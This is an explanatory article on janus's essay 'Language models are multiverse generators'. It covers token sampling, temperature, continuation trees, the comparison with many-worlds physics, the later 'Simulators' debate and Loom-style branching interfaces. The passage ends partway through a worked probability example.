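# "Language models are multiverse generators": janus's essay and the branching view of language models

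## How a language model writes, and where the essay came from

"Language models are multiverse generators" is an essay that the pseudonymous writer janus published in 2021 on the website generative.ink. A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict how a piece of writing continues. The essay compares such a model to a physical law, and the text the model writes to a universe evolving under that law. Because most prompts have more than one plausible continuation, the law allows a branching set of futures, which janus calls a multiverse, after the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics.

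The comparison helped inspire Loom, janus's tool for writing with a language model, and contributed to "Simulators", a 2022 post that became popular among people who work on AI safety.

### One token at a time

A language model works on tokens, each a word or part of a word, from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-3, the OpenAI model janus was using, has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. Given some text, the model computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary. These probabilities sum to 1 and form the next-token distribution. A separate, much simpler program then draws one token at random according to this distribution, a step called sampling. The program appends the token to the text and feeds the longer text back into the model, which computes a new distribution. The loop repeats until the text is long enough or the model produces a token that marks the end.

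Given the same text, the model computes the same distribution over next tokens, up to small rounding differences. Two runs from one prompt diverge only because the sampler randomly draws different tokens. Each drawn token stays in the text, and on the next pass a model like GPT-3 processes it the same way as the prompt, with nothing to mark which words a person wrote. The model then continues from that token even if it was a poor choice.

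*Janus' GPT Wrangling*, a September 2022 post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives a comic example. GPT-3 was prone to repeating one sentence over and over. Its training text included web pages about its predecessor, GPT-2, and many of those pages showed GPT-2 stuck in the same kind of loop. So after repeating itself for a while, GPT-3 would sometimes stop and add a remark that the passage was a sample of a language model's output. According to the post, GPT-3 could do this without self-knowledge, because the repetition was now part of the text and such repetition often came with such a remark on the web.

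### Temperature

What the model actually computes for each token *i* is a score, *z_i*, which can be any number. A standard formula turns the scores into probabilities:

*p_i* = exp(*z_i*/*T*) / Σ_j exp(*z_j*/*T*)

The sum in the denominator runs over the whole vocabulary and only makes the probabilities add up to 1, so *p_i* ∝ exp(*z_i*/*T*). The temperature *T* is a positive number that the user chooses. Its name comes from physics, where an expression of the same form gives the probability that a system at a given temperature is in each of its states.

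At *T* = 1 the probabilities are the ones that training produced. A lower temperature widens the gaps between them. Suppose only two tokens are possible, with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4 at *T* = 1. Halving the temperature squares both numbers, to 0.36 and 0.16, and dividing each by their total of 0.52 gives about 0.69 and 0.31. Doubling the temperature takes square roots instead, which gives about 0.55 and 0.45 after the same division by the total. As *T* approaches zero, the probability of the most likely token approaches 1, and the model writes the same text on every run.

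Many systems have a second setting, top-p, which keeps the most probable tokens until their probabilities together reach *p* and drops the rest. At *p* = 1 it drops nothing, so people who want to study a model's unaltered distribution set both values to 1. *How LLMs Build Fictional Worlds* (2026), a study of setting and space in machine-written fiction, gave four models the opening sentences of human-written texts and collected 8,000 stories with both values at 1, so that differences between the stories would reflect the models and not the sampling settings.

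### The continuation tree

Running the loop several times from one prompt produces several texts. *Multiversal views on language models* (Reynolds and McDonell, 2021) proposes keeping all of them and continuing each in turn, which produces a tree. The full continuation tree of a prompt contains every text the model could write from that prompt, arranged by where the texts diverge. A branch is one path through the tree.

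As an example with invented numbers, suppose the prompt is "At breakfast she opened the" and the next token can only be "door", with probability 0.6, or "letter", with probability 0.4. After "door", the model gives 0.4 to "and", 0.35 to "to" and 0.25 to "slowly". After "letter", it gives 0.9 to "from" and 0.1 to "and". That makes five branches, each two tokens long.

| Branch | Steps at *T* = 1 | Probability at *T* = 1 | Probability at *T* = 0.5 |
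|---|---|---|---|
| door and | 0.6 × 0.4 | 0.24 | 0.321 |
| door to | 0.6 × 0.35 | 0.21 | 0.246 |
| door slowly | 0.6 × 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.125 |
| letter from | 0.4 × 0.9 | 0.36 | 0.304 |
| letter and | 0.4 × 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.004 |

The probability of a branch is the product of its steps. The sampler draws "door" in six runs out of ten, and in four-tenths of those runs it then draws "and", which comes to 24 runs in a hundred. For a text of *n* tokens the rule is

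*P*(*x*₁, …, *x_n* | prompt) = *P*(*x*₁ | prompt) × *P*(*x*₂ | prompt, *x*₁) × … × *P*(*x_n* | prompt, *x*₁, …, *x*_{*n*−1}).

The probabilities of the five branches must sum to 1. The second-step probabilities after each first word add up to 1, so the three branches that begin with "door" divide its 0.6 among themselves, and the two that begin with "letter" divide the other 0.4. Every later step divides the existing branches in the same way, so the total stays 1 however deep the tree grows.

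Lowering the temperature can change which branch is most probable, as well as making unlikely branches rarer. In the example, the most probable branch at *T* = 1, "letter from" (0.36), starts with the less probable token. A program that always took the most probable token would instead write "door and", which has a probability of only 0.24 at *T* = 1. The last column shows that "door and" is already more probable than "letter from" at *T* = 0.5. This happens because the formula sharpens the probabilities at each step separately, without accounting for the tokens that could follow.

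The number of branches grows exponentially with length. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 2.5 billion possible texts of two tokens, about 10^47 of ten tokens and about 10^470 of a hundred. Nearly all of these are gibberish with a probability close to zero, so a more useful measure is the branching factor, the effective number of plausible next steps at a given point. If the branching factor were two at every step, there would still be about 10^30 possible texts of a hundred tokens. In practice it varies considerably within a text. Reynolds and McDonell point out that sometimes there is essentially one right next token, and that the model often gives it a probability above 99%. The stories in *How LLMs Build Fictional Worlds* average between 6,500 and 9,400 words, depending on the model. Even if only one word in ten offered an even choice between two options, a story of 6,500 words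 could still go roughly 10^196 ways.

Nobody can write out such a tree, but we can sample from it, as a pollster samples from an electorate. A thousand independent continuations of one prompt are enough to estimate, to within about three percentage points, the probability that the letter brings bad news.

### Base models and chat models

The version of GPT-3 that OpenAI released in 2020 was a base model, meaning it was trained only to predict the next token of existing text. A base model continues whatever document it is given, so it may follow a question with an answer or with four more questions, as in an exam paper or a list of frequently asked questions. To get a useful output, a user has to write the beginning of a document in which that output would naturally come next. For example, janus found that GPT-3 sorted lists of numbers better when the prompt looked like a demonstration of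 Python's sorting function. A plain request to sort a list could just as well be followed by a person's faulty attempt.

A chat model is a base model that its developer has trained further to act as an assistant. In a common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people judge the model's answers and the developer adjusts the model to produce more answers like the ones they preferred. This training changes the model's probabilities, sometimes drastically, but the loop and the arithmetic of the tree stay the same.

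*Janus' GPT Wrangling* describes an early case in which janus asked two versions of GPT-3 for a random number at the same temperature. The older version gave varied replies, and when it failed at the task, it failed differently each time. The newer one, InstructGPT, which OpenAI had trained with human feedback, almost always answered 63, and when it did not, it usually answered 66. Rewording the request would make it settle on some other number. The post describes InstructGPT as seeming "colder" than its predecessor, although the temperature was the same. This is one informal demonstration with one kind of prompt, but it illustrates the difference between lowering the temperature and training a model further. Temperature rescales the scores *z_i*, while further training replaces them with different ones, so turning the temperature back up flattens the new distribution without restoring the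 old one.

According to the post, the model's displayed probability for 63 was 36%, yet the number came up more often than that. A sampling temperature below 1 would explain the difference if the displayed probabilities were for *T* = 1, since lowering the temperature makes the most likely token more likely.

The essay predates InstructGPT. In 2021, janus had in mind the multiverse of a base model, whose continuations vary much more widely than InstructGPT's.

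### Many worlds, AI Dungeon and a workshop paper

Quantum mechanics gives probabilities for the possible results of a measurement. In the textbook account, only one of those results becomes real when the measurement takes place. In 1957, the physicist Hugh Everett proposed what is now known as the many-worlds interpretation, in which every possible result occurs, each in its own branch. The observer branches too, so each copy sees a single definite result. The branches quickly become unable, in practice, to affect one another.

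Reynolds and McDonell apply this picture directly to GPT-3. They treat the prompt as the present and its possible continuations as a "functionally infinite multitude" of futures, although ordinary sampling produces only one per run.

The idea grew out of the hundreds of hours janus spent with GPT-3 after it appeared in 2020, at first through AI Dungeon, a text adventure game. According to *2019*, an article about the game in the series *50 Years of Text Games*, Nick Walton created it and it launched on April 15, 2019. In one of its openings, the player enters a dungeon with a sword and shield to hunt the necromancer who killed their family. From there, the player types whatever they like and a GPT model writes what happens next, whereas older text adventures followed a script.

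The game allowed a player to retry a passage but saved only one version of the story. In a post that *Multiverse Writing* quotes at length, janus explains that a player could get around this by duplicating the whole adventure, but nothing recorded that the copies had split from the same point, and after a few splits they became impossible to keep straight. Janus had nonetheless found branching "a great power multiplier for co-writing with language models". After getting access to GPT-3 through OpenAI's API, which lets a programmer's own software send text to the model, janus used it to build Loom, which keeps the branches together and so made the tree a way of working with GPT-3 as well as a theory about it.

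In February 2021 Laria Reynolds and Kyle McDonell released the paper that sets out the same framework, which is for people who design software for writers. A version appeared in the workshop proceedings of that April's ACM conference on intelligent user interfaces. Reynolds and McDonell argue that someone halfway through a novel is unsure both of what will happen (will the hero find a way out?) and of what is already true (is the mysterious mentor good or evil?), and that much of a story's meaning comes from the possibilities the reader keeps open. On this view, writers and readers were handling multiverses long before language models, and the right interface would let them do so with a model's help.

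janus did not post the essay on LessWrong, the forum where much of the AI safety community publishes. Another user shared a link to it there only after "Simulators" had appeared, describing it as an analogy with a playful metaphysical frame and saying that it deserved the forum's attention.

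## The comparison with many worlds, and how it led to "Simulators"

*Link to Language models are multiverse generators*, the LessWrong post that shared the essay, compares language models to "laws driving the evolution of Everettian quantum multiverses". The comparison pairs each part of text generation with a part of physics.

| In many-worlds physics | In text generation |
|---|---|
| The present state of the universe | The prompt and everything added to it so far |
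| The physical law | The model |
| A measurement | Sampling a token |
| A branch of the universe | One continuation of the prompt |

In the breakfast example above, "At breakfast she opened the" is the present state. The next word could be "door" or "letter", and drawing "letter" is like getting that result from a measurement. From then on the story contains a letter, just as a physicist who has heard a detector click is in a branch where it clicked.

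Reynolds and McDonell also compare language models to a virtual reality generator imagined by David Deutsch, a founder of quantum computing and a prominent defender of many worlds. The generator could produce any physically possible environment and work out how everything in it would respond to a visitor's actions. Reynolds and McDonell see language models as a first approximation to this machine, though still far short of it. Given a description of some objects in ordinary language, a model can write out many of the things that might happen when they interact. In one respect, Deutsch's machine resembles GPT-3 more closely than a physical law does, because users of both can step in and change the scene.

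### Testing the comparison

Written as an argument, the comparison has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A model with fixed settings gives every continuation a probability.
2. One rule governs the whole tree.
3. Branches develop separately once they split.
4. So the model stands to its text as quantum law stands to a branching world.

The premises are well supported. The formula that turns scores into probabilities never gives a token a probability of exactly zero, so at any temperature above zero even gibberish has a tiny chance of being generated. A top-p setting below 1 rules some tokens out, but this only removes branches from the tree, and those that remain still have definite probabilities.

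The model's internal numbers stay fixed while it writes, so the same rule applies at every point in the tree and only the text changes. In an early 2023 post on "semiotic physics", Jan K describes this as a dynamical system, which in mathematics is a state that changes over time according to a rule. The state is the text, and the model supplies the rule.

An experiment in the same post shows how strongly the rule's output can depend on earlier text. Jan K had ada, a small OpenAI model, produce series of coin flips by allowing it only the tokens 0 and 1. With a fair coin the flips are independent, and any particular series of 20 has a probability of about one in a million. But after four or five identical results in a row, the model gave a high probability to the same result again. If the first five zeros each had a probability of 0.5 and the next fifteen each had 0.98, a run of 20 zeros would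 have a probability of about one in 43. The rule stays the same from flip to flip, but it takes the whole text as its input, so past flips are part of the present state.

The branches are also separate. When the model computes what follows "door", it has no access to anything it wrote after "letter". This separation is more complete than in quantum mechanics, where branches lose contact only in practice. But the model can lose the ability to distinguish two branches. GPT-3 could process only about 2,000 tokens at once, so it eventually lost access to the beginning of a long text. If two branches differed only in the part it could no longer access, the model would give them the same probabilities from then on.

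The conclusion does not follow from these premises, because they leave out what is distinctive about quantum mechanics. A quantum law works with amplitudes, which are numbers that can be negative or complex, and the square of an amplitude's size gives a probability. When a result can come about in two ways that leave no trace of which one occurred, physicists add the amplitudes before squaring. Suppose a photon can reach a detector by two paths, with amplitudes of 1/2 and −1/2. Either path alone would give a probability of 1/4. With both open, the probability is

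(1/2 − 1/2)² = 0.

The detector never fires, but blocking one of the paths makes it start firing. This effect is called interference. It has no counterpart in a continuation tree, where an extra route to a result can only raise its probability. In the breakfast example, "and" can be the second word after either "door" or "letter", so its total probability is 0.24 + 0.04 = 0.28.

A defender of the comparison can reply that it concerns branches that have already stopped interfering. Reynolds and McDonell do write of decoherent branches, which are too entangled with their surroundings to interfere in practice, and ordinary probabilities work for those branches as well. But without interference, the comparison loses its main reason for invoking many worlds, because Deutsch's case for the reality of other branches rests on interference, and text generation offers no such evidence.

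Unlike Everett's branches, the branches of a text do not all occur. A program that writes one text of a hundred tokens computes a hundred next-token distributions, all along the path it takes. If it draws "door", it does not compute the probabilities of what could have followed "letter". The model determines those probabilities only in the sense that a formula determines values nobody has calculated.

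A single world with chance events therefore fits the premises equally well. It too can have one fixed rule, a probability for every possible history, and no contact between alternatives. Jan K's mathematics uses only ordinary probability. The post also compares sampling to the collapse of a quantum wave, which turns one possibility into reality. Collapse is part of textbook quantum mechanics, but Everett's proposal removes it.

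Reynolds and McDonell open their discussion of physics by saying that quantum mechanics makes the future "fundamentally indeterminate". That is true of the textbook account but not of many worlds, in which the state of the whole universe evolves deterministically and chance appears only to observers inside a branch, who cannot predict which result they will see. Text generation resembles both accounts. The prompt, model and settings fix every probability in the tree before the sampler draws anything, so the tree as a whole is deterministic, much like Everett's universe. A single run then turns one possible future into an actual text by chance, as in the textbook account.

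One of janus's later uses of the comparison works under either account. Janus credits *Language Ex Machina*, a document for which janus generated many branches with a model, with the thought that much of the complexity of our own branch comes from "gratuitous bits of specification" added at each measurement. In text, the model determines which stories are likely, and the sampler's random choices add the bits that single one out. Drawing a continuation with probability *p* adds −log₂ *p* bits, so "letter from", at 0.36, adds about 1.5 bits, and "letter and", at 0.04, adds about 4.6.

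### Would a chess engine count?

A different objection, from a LessWrong commenter, is that many other programs would also count as multiverse generators. Examples include Stockfish, a chess engine; AlphaZero, which taught itself chess and Go; and PioSolver, which works out poker strategies. Each program gives the available moves numerical ratings, and the formula that language models use can turn those ratings into probabilities. The possible games then form an enormous tree that keeps splitting into finer branches.

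The commenter suspected that an essay titled "Stockfish is a multiverse generator" would be much the same but seem far less insightful, because people read meaning into text so easily. The commenter noted some small differences. Chess positions can repeat, so the possible games do not strictly form a tree, and a poker hand can branch only a limited number of times. Still, the commenter found it natural to think of language models as multiverse generators and got useful ideas from it.

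The best reply is that text can describe almost any situation. A branch of a chess game contains only positions on a board, but a branch of a story can also include the losing player, their plan to knock over the board, and whether the plan succeeds. Because text can include people who want things and act on what they believe, it resembles a world much more than a chess game does.

AlphaZero was trained to win, so its probabilities favour strong moves, whereas a base model was trained to match how existing texts continue. In the later debate about "Simulators", one participant pointed out that if you give AlphaZero the first 20 moves of a game by the chess champion Magnus Carlsen, it won't continue like Carlsen.

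These are good reasons to find a language model's tree more interesting than Stockfish's, but they concern what the branches contain and where the probabilities come from. Neither has to do with branching itself, so the objection holds against any claim that branching makes language models special. It doesn't affect the half of the comparison that "Simulators" develops, which treats the model as a general rule that can carry forward almost anything words can describe.

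### What "Simulators" kept and added

Janus published "Simulators" in September 2022, about three months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The post still treats the model as a law. It calls the model a simulator, and it calls a character or process that evolves under that law in the model's text a simulacrum. One of janus's illustrations is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to a fixed rule. A small pattern called a glider can travel across the grid, but the rule doesn't mention gliders and still applies after a glider disappears.

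The distinction matters when someone judges a model by its output. A student's failing an exam doesn't show a limit of the laws of physics, since another student may pass under the same laws. Janus argues that, similarly, a wrong answer to one prompt shows what one simulacrum did, and another prompt may produce a more capable one. Janus adds that the parallel is imperfect, because laws and states play different roles in physics and in GPT. A person's knowledge of history is in the person, not in the laws of physics, whereas much of what a character in GPT's text appears to know comes from the model.

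Earlier writers on AI safety had sorted advanced AI systems into a few types. An agent acts to achieve a goal, an oracle gives true answers to questions, a genie carries out a command and waits for the next one, and a tool performs a specific task. Janus argues that GPT can behave like any of these, but that none describes it well.

- **Agent:** GPT can write a villain with an elaborate plan, and it can just as readily write the detective who foils it. It also learned by predicting existing text, so its own output had no consequences during training that could affect its score. Training therefore gave it no incentive to steer a conversation toward topics that are easier to predict.
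- **Oracle:** Training rewarded GPT for realistic continuations, and people often give wrong answers. A false answer can therefore be a good prediction.
- **Genie or tool:** Following instructions and doing useful tasks are only some of the many patterns in human writing that GPT learned to continue.

Janus also proposes a "prediction orthogonality thesis" that a model trained to predict can simulate agents with any goals and any level of skill, up to the limit of the model's own power. A character's goals are therefore a poor guide to the model's goals, if it has any.

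Many worlds plays only a small part in the post. janus writes that knowing the conditional structure of the universe (what is expected to happen under which conditions) is knowing its laws of physics. A footnote to "universe" reads "actually, the multiverse, if physics is stochastic". Stochastic means involving chance, so "multiverse" here covers all the futures that such physics allows, and the argument does not depend on Everett being right.

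The post also identifies an important difference between GPT and physics. A physical law acts on the full state of the world, but a prompt is only a partial description that could fit many situations, so GPT has to treat it as evidence about what is going on. In a table comparing kinds of simulator, janus lists this property for GPT but not for physics. Jan K similarly argues that GPT-like systems have limited computing power and must infer how things change from a finite number of incomplete examples, so their "laws" probably depend heavily on the training data and on how the model is built.

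How directly the essay led to "Simulators" is only partly documented. Janus wrote that generating the multiverse for *Language Ex Machina* helped to form and clarify many ideas central to the series of posts that "Simulators" began. *Preface to Simulacra and Simulation*, the introduction to a printed collection of janus's writing, calls simulators and multiverse generators probably janus's two most important concepts, and describes a simulator's branching predictions as a kind of multiverse. However, janus said that the ideas in "Simulators" had mostly formed two years before its publication, which would put them before the 2021 essay. The model-as-law comparison appears in both the essay and "Simulators", so it is reasonable to infer that one influenced the other, but janus may have developed both from the same early experience with GPT-3.

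### The dispute over "simulator"

A reviewer on LessWrong rejects the post's core thesis. The reviewer takes a simulator to be something that learns how a system changes from one moment to the next and predicts its future by applying that rule repeatedly. The reviewer doubts that GPT-4 predicts text this way, and gives the example of a web page that lists a hash followed by the text that produced it. A hash is a short code that is easy to compute from a text but practically impossible to reverse. Whoever made the page started with the text, computed the hash and put the hash first. Simulating that person's actions would not help a model that has seen only the hash, because the person had the text from the start. To predict the text reliably, the model would have to reverse the hash, which is far harder than anything the page's author did.

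In reply, another commenter distinguished two ways of understanding "GPT is a simulator". According to this commenter, janus means that generating text is itself a simulation. The text is the state of the simulated world, and GPT supplies the rule for extending it by one token at each step. This implies almost nothing about how the model computes the token. The commenter rejected the other reading, in which GPT contains a representation of the physical Earth, moves it forward in time and reads off the next word.

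The reviewer responded that this makes the claim too weak to be useful, since nearly any system that feeds its results back into itself would be a simulator, including AlphaZero, which explores possible games move by move. This is close to the Stockfish objection, and the defenders again answered by pointing to training. They said that a model that has learned to match its training text can continue in the manner of many different people, which AlphaZero cannot do. One of them offered a rule of thumb for base models, which is to work out what real process most likely produced the text so far and then predict what that process would write next. The rule has exceptions, since GPT would fail to factor a very large number even if the text clearly called for the factors. The reviewer replied that the rule mostly restates what the model is trained to do.

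The rule of thumb does restate the training task, but people can draw the wrong conclusions without it. Someone who thinks of a base model as an oracle would expect it to answer a question as well as it can, whereas the rule of thumb implies that after a page of bad answers, the model is likely to produce another bad one. The simulator idea can also mislead. The reviewer had seen people infer from it that models could never surpass humans, because they only simulate human thinking, and pointed out that models had already surpassed humans on some tasks.

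*Two problems with 'Simulators' as a frame* recommends dropping the term and asking directly what the model would predict for the next token. It argues, among other things, that a "simulation" in janus's sense does not correspond to any single simulation of reality. A defender of "Simulators" conceded that the simulator idea is no more accurate than talking about next-token prediction, but argued that its vocabulary sometimes compresses the relevant ideas and makes them easier to think with. Janus later described "Simulators" as saying mostly obvious and uncontroversial things. That seems right on the narrower reading, which leaves the question of how the model makes its predictions to experiments on the model.

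The academic paper *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023) later used both sets of terms. It adopts janus's terms simulator and simulacrum, and it captions a diagram of a branching conversation "Large language models are multiverse generators". It compares a chat model to a player in a game of 20 questions who never settles on a secret object. All the objects that fit the answers so far remain possible, in what the paper calls a superposition, and each new answer rules some of them out. The paper treats the characters a model might be playing in the same way, but notes that this does not mean the model explicitly represents them. "Superposition" is also a term from quantum mechanics, but this use of it requires only ordinary uncertainty.

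*Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being* (2025) uses the same picture, with a superposition of simulacra in "a multiverse of possible conversations branching into the future". It also points out that a user can go back to an earlier point in a conversation and continue differently, without losing the branches already visited.

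## Loom: a tool for exploring branching text

Loom is janus's program for writing with a language model and keeping every continuation the model produces. Its documentation, *loom*, calls it "an interface for writing branching texts with generative language models". Loom stores the text in nodes, each holding a passage of any length. A node's parent holds the passage before it, and its children hold alternative passages that could come next.

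### A session

Suppose a writer types the breakfast sentence from earlier, "At breakfast she opened the", and asks for four continuations. Loom gets four samples from the model and attaches them to the prompt as children. In one, she opens the door and finds the garden flooded, and in another, she opens a letter from a brother she believed dead. The other two are dull. The writer picks the letter, changes "brother" to "sister" and asks for four more continuations, which the model bases on the edited text. Three passages later, the sister has come home and the story has gone flat, so the writer goes back to the letter and generates four new continuations from there. The story now branches at the letter, and the tree still contains the homecoming and the flooded garden.

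Loom's GitHub page, also titled *loom*, lists dozens of commands. A writer can save an edit as a new sibling, leaving the original passage intact, or select a single token and step through alternatives to it. Nodes can also carry a "memory", hidden text that goes to the model along with the story. This helps with a model like GPT-3, which lost access to the beginning of a long text.

Loom has two main views. The tree view draws the nodes as a diagram, where the writer can expand, collapse and rearrange branches. The reading view shows a single history, from the first node to the current one, as continuous text. The model continues from this same text, plus any hidden memory.

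Loom can merge a node with its parent, which joins the two passages without changing their wording. Joining two storylines at a shared node is harder. Reynolds and McDonell discuss nodes with several parents, and even cycles, in which a story returns to an earlier node. For example, if "She put on her coat" could follow both the flood and the letter, both storylines could run through that one node. But the model's next-token distribution depends on the whole text, so the probabilities for what follows the coat would differ between the two storylines, and the program would have to choose which history to send to the model.

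### The block multiverse

The tree view gives two generated continuations equal prominence, even if one had a probability of 0.5 and the other 0.001. Loom's "block multiverse" display shows the probabilities. Each possible token is a block whose height represents its probability, and the blocks for the tokens that could follow it split that height. In the breakfast example, "door" takes up 60% of the first column and "letter" 40%. In the second column, "from" after "letter" takes up 36%.

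After a few tokens most blocks are too thin to see, so the writer can click on one to enlarge it to full height, which is called renormalizing. Clicking on "letter" divides the height of everything after it by 0.4, so the "from" block grows from 36% to 90%. The writer can then extend the display from that point. The writer can also type in a real continuation, which Loom colours black, and see the probability the model gave each of its tokens.

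The display needs no random sampling, but it can only show a short way ahead in the text, because finding what could follow each block takes another run of the model and the number of blocks grows with every column.

### Adaptive branching

A program that grows a tree automatically needs a rule for where to split it. The simplest is to split in two at every token, which gives 2¹⁰ = 1,024 branches after ten steps. Two branches are too many where the model gives one token a probability of 0.99, because the second branch has to start with a token from the remaining 1%, which is often a mistake. Two are too few where five tokens are plausible, because the other three are left out.

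Reynolds and McDonell describe an adaptive method that samples distinct tokens until their combined probability passes a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.9 and the most likely token has a probability of 0.99. The first draw will pick that token 99% of the time, passing the threshold with one branch. Otherwise, the program needs at least one more branch.

Suppose instead that the probabilities are 0.40, 0.30, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05. Added from most to least likely, they reach 0.40, 0.70, 0.85 and then 0.95, so the program makes four branches. A top-p setting of 0.9 would keep the same four tokens. If the program draws tokens at random, it makes four or five branches, depending on their order. If eight of ten steps were like the first case and two like the second, the tree would typically have 4 × 4 = 16 branches instead of 1,024.

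The method works with tokens, regardless of their meaning. It may give "letter" and "envelope" separate branches that tell the same story. If the model gives "guilty" a probability of 0.92 and "not" 0.08, the program will usually stop after "guilty" and miss the acquittal. A higher threshold would catch more such cases but also produce more branches.

### The 2021 user test

Reynolds and McDonell tested the interface with a few beta users, some of whom reported a new sense of creative freedom. They had no control group using GPT-3 in an ordinary text box, so that feeling may have come from the model, which was less than a year old, rather than from the tree.

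In the test, users also became passive, because generating text was easy and editing it was hard. This makes sense if a keystroke produces several new paragraphs while fixing a sentence takes effort, since picking the best available branch is then less work than writing a better one. A test this small and informal gives only an early warning, but the problem matters for any tool of this kind. Loom is supposed to extend a writer's imagination, and a passive user mostly chooses among the model's ideas.

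### What a person's choices add

A person who chooses among branches still contributes information, and that contribution can be measured in bits. Sampling a token of probability *p* supplies −log₂ *p* bits, and a person who picks one of eight branches adds up to log₂ 8 = 3 more. The choice adds all three bits only if the eight branches were equally likely to be picked. If seven of them are gibberish, the choice is predictable and adds almost no information. The essayist Gwern takes a similar approach in *good ai samples*, treating people who work with generative models as editors and curators and asking how many bits of information their choices supply.

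Choosing one of eight branches supplies three bits. If each branch is 50 tokens long and the average token adds two bits, the sampler supplies about 100 bits per branch. But the sampler's bits are random, whereas a person can make every choice serve the same purpose. Ten choices among eight branches supply 30 bits, so someone choosing at random from the same options would pick the same ten branches about once in a billion attempts.

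Code-davinci-002, an OpenAI base model, wrote nearly all of *Language Ex Machina*, starting from little more than the first heading, "Natural Language as Executable Code". Janus chose among the branches on Loom and made occasional small edits, steering the text toward particular ideas. Janus wrote almost none of the words but considered the content largely janus's own.

The essay also contains links that lead nowhere and an invented quotation from the physicist Richard Feynman. One reader refused to trust any of it for that reason, while others called it profound. The two reactions are compatible, because janus selected for interesting ideas without requiring every statement to be true. This selection could make the essay more interesting without making it more accurate.

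For the same reason, curated text is weak evidence of a model's typical output. *Language Ex Machina* shows that code-davinci-002 could write those passages, but not how often it would write anything as good, because readers don't see any branches janus discarded.

*Janus' GPT Wrangling* presents a Harry Potter story, written with GPT-3, in which the characters come close to describing the system that is writing them. It calls the story a "rigged demo" because Janus spent a long time choosing among branches and picked a favourite, and the blog then quoted the best parts of it.

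A saved Loom tree is better evidence of how the model behaves than the finished story is, because it includes the rejected branches unless the writer deleted them. But every branch deep in the tree continues text that a person chose, so even in a complete tree, those branches show what the model does after curated text. Finding out what the model typically does with a prompt requires generating many continuations of that prompt and counting all of them.

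### Gwern's shared game trees

In the 2021 essay *Choose-Your-Own-Adventure AI Dungeon Games*, Gwern proposed a different use for the tree. AI Dungeon ran an expensive model on every turn and showed each player only one branch. Gwern thought GPT-3 wrote well if someone picked the best of 20 samples, but that the other 19 ranged from "meh" to "atrocious". Few players had the patience or money to generate and sort through that many samples.

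The essay suggests that all players share one tree. Each page would offer about five actions, and choosing one would load its outcome from a database. The model would write new text only when a player reached a point in the tree that nobody had visited. Players' choices and votes would gradually weed out weak options. Players would also tend to avoid contradictions, which would make up for the model's poor memory.

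The plan depends on the limited menu, because if players could type anything, two of them would rarely take the same path and storing the results would be of little use. The main drawback Gwern identifies is privacy, since people may not want others to read their adventures.

In Loom one person curates the tree, whereas here thousands would curate it together. This would give newcomers a much better game but a misleading impression of the model behind it.

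### Later versions of Loom, and branching in ChatGPT

Other programmers have since built their own versions. *Loom plugin for Obsidian* describes one for a popular note-taking program. Pressing Ctrl+Space adds several continuations at the cursor, and a sidebar shows the tree. The plugin is designed for exploring base models. Its audience is small, with 5,970 downloads listed on Obsidian Stats in May 2026. Tapestry Loom, a separate program, is also designed for exploring base models.

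*textile*, a version that looks like a Game Boy, can also choose between branches automatically. In its "auto-loom" mode, the model writes several branches, picks one to continue and repeats the process up to 25 times. The resulting story is still a product of selection, but it reflects the model's choices rather than a person's.

OpenAI brought branching to a much larger audience in September 2025, when it added the feature to ChatGPT. According to Ars Technica's *ChatGPT’s new branching feature is a good reminder* (2025), a user can pick any message and select "Branch in new chat". This opens a second conversation with the same history up to that point and leaves the first one unchanged.

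It is a tidier form of what janus used to do in AI Dungeon by duplicating whole adventures, and it has some of the same limits. On OpenAI's user forum, Mohitupa's *Branching conversations for long-term learning and projects* asks for a collapsible tree, so that side questions don't clutter a course of lessons. Another user's *Feature-Request* asks for a visual map of branches. Both requests were on the forum in July 2026.

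A ChatGPT user usually branches a conversation to ask something else, so the branches contain different user messages. Sibling branches in Loom continue the same text and differ only because the sampler drew different tokens.

### The "conceptual multiverse"

In a third kind of tree, the branches differ in their assumptions. *Navigating the Conceptual Multiverse* (Ye, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for open-ended questions such as "Should we fear death?" The user first chooses how to approach the question, for instance by considering what death takes away or what it is like to face it. Each choice leads to further questions and eventually to an answer. The user can change any earlier decision and see where the new path leads.

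The paper mentions that Loom used the word "multiverse" in 2021, but takes its own name from multiverse analysis in statistics. Two statisticians with the same data can reach different conclusions by making different reasonable choices, such as which outliers to exclude. A multiverse analysis repeats the analysis with many combinations of those choices and reports how the result changes.

Sampling alone would not produce this kind of tree, because eight continuations from Loom might all rest on the same unstated assumption without anything in the tree showing it. Ye and colleagues therefore have AI agents write out the decisions, check them and repair the faulty ones. One check is for reasonable options that are missing, and another is for options that commit the user to more than their wording suggests. The philosophy trees average 60 decisions and 140 answers.

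Fifteen students tried the system, five of them on philosophy. These five developed a position with ChatGPT, wrote a short essay, explored the tree, and then revised the essay. One reversed their answer, one restructured the essay, two changed a definition or conclusion, and one added open questions at the end. But everyone used ChatGPT first, and no comparison group spent the extra time just thinking, so some of the revisions might have happened anyway. One participant found the system very helpful overall but worried about "abdicating my inquiry to the structure", which recalls the passivity of Loom's early users.

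Counting the answers in such a tree is not a reliable way to find the correct one. *What a multiverse good for anyway?* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, warns that in multiverse analysis, how often a result appears need not indicate whether it is correct. The count depends on which paths someone decided to include, and experts may disagree about that as much as they would about a single analysis. If 100 of the 140 answers about death are that we should fear it, the agents may have written more paths that lead there. Counting uncurated samples from a single prompt does estimate how often the model gives each answer, but the most frequent answer can still be wrong.

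## What branching says about how models behave

A continuation tree branches partly because events can unfold in different ways even from one fully settled situation, as when a tossed coin may land heads or tails. Reynolds and McDonell call this dynamic multiplicity. The tree also branches because the text leaves facts unstated and so could be describing many different situations, which they call interpretational multiplicity. If a story never mentions what is in a desk drawer, someone may find a gun there in one branch and nothing in another.

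### The mentor who may be good or evil

Take Reynolds and McDonell's mysterious mentor and suppose, with invented numbers, that the story so far makes him good with probability 0.7 and evil with probability 0.3. A good mentor would lock the door behind the hero with probability 0.1, and an evil one with probability 0.5. The probability that he locks it is then

0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.07 + 0.15 = 0.22.

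If the sampler draws a branch in which he does lock it, the probability that he is evil rises to

0.15 / 0.22 ≈ 0.68.

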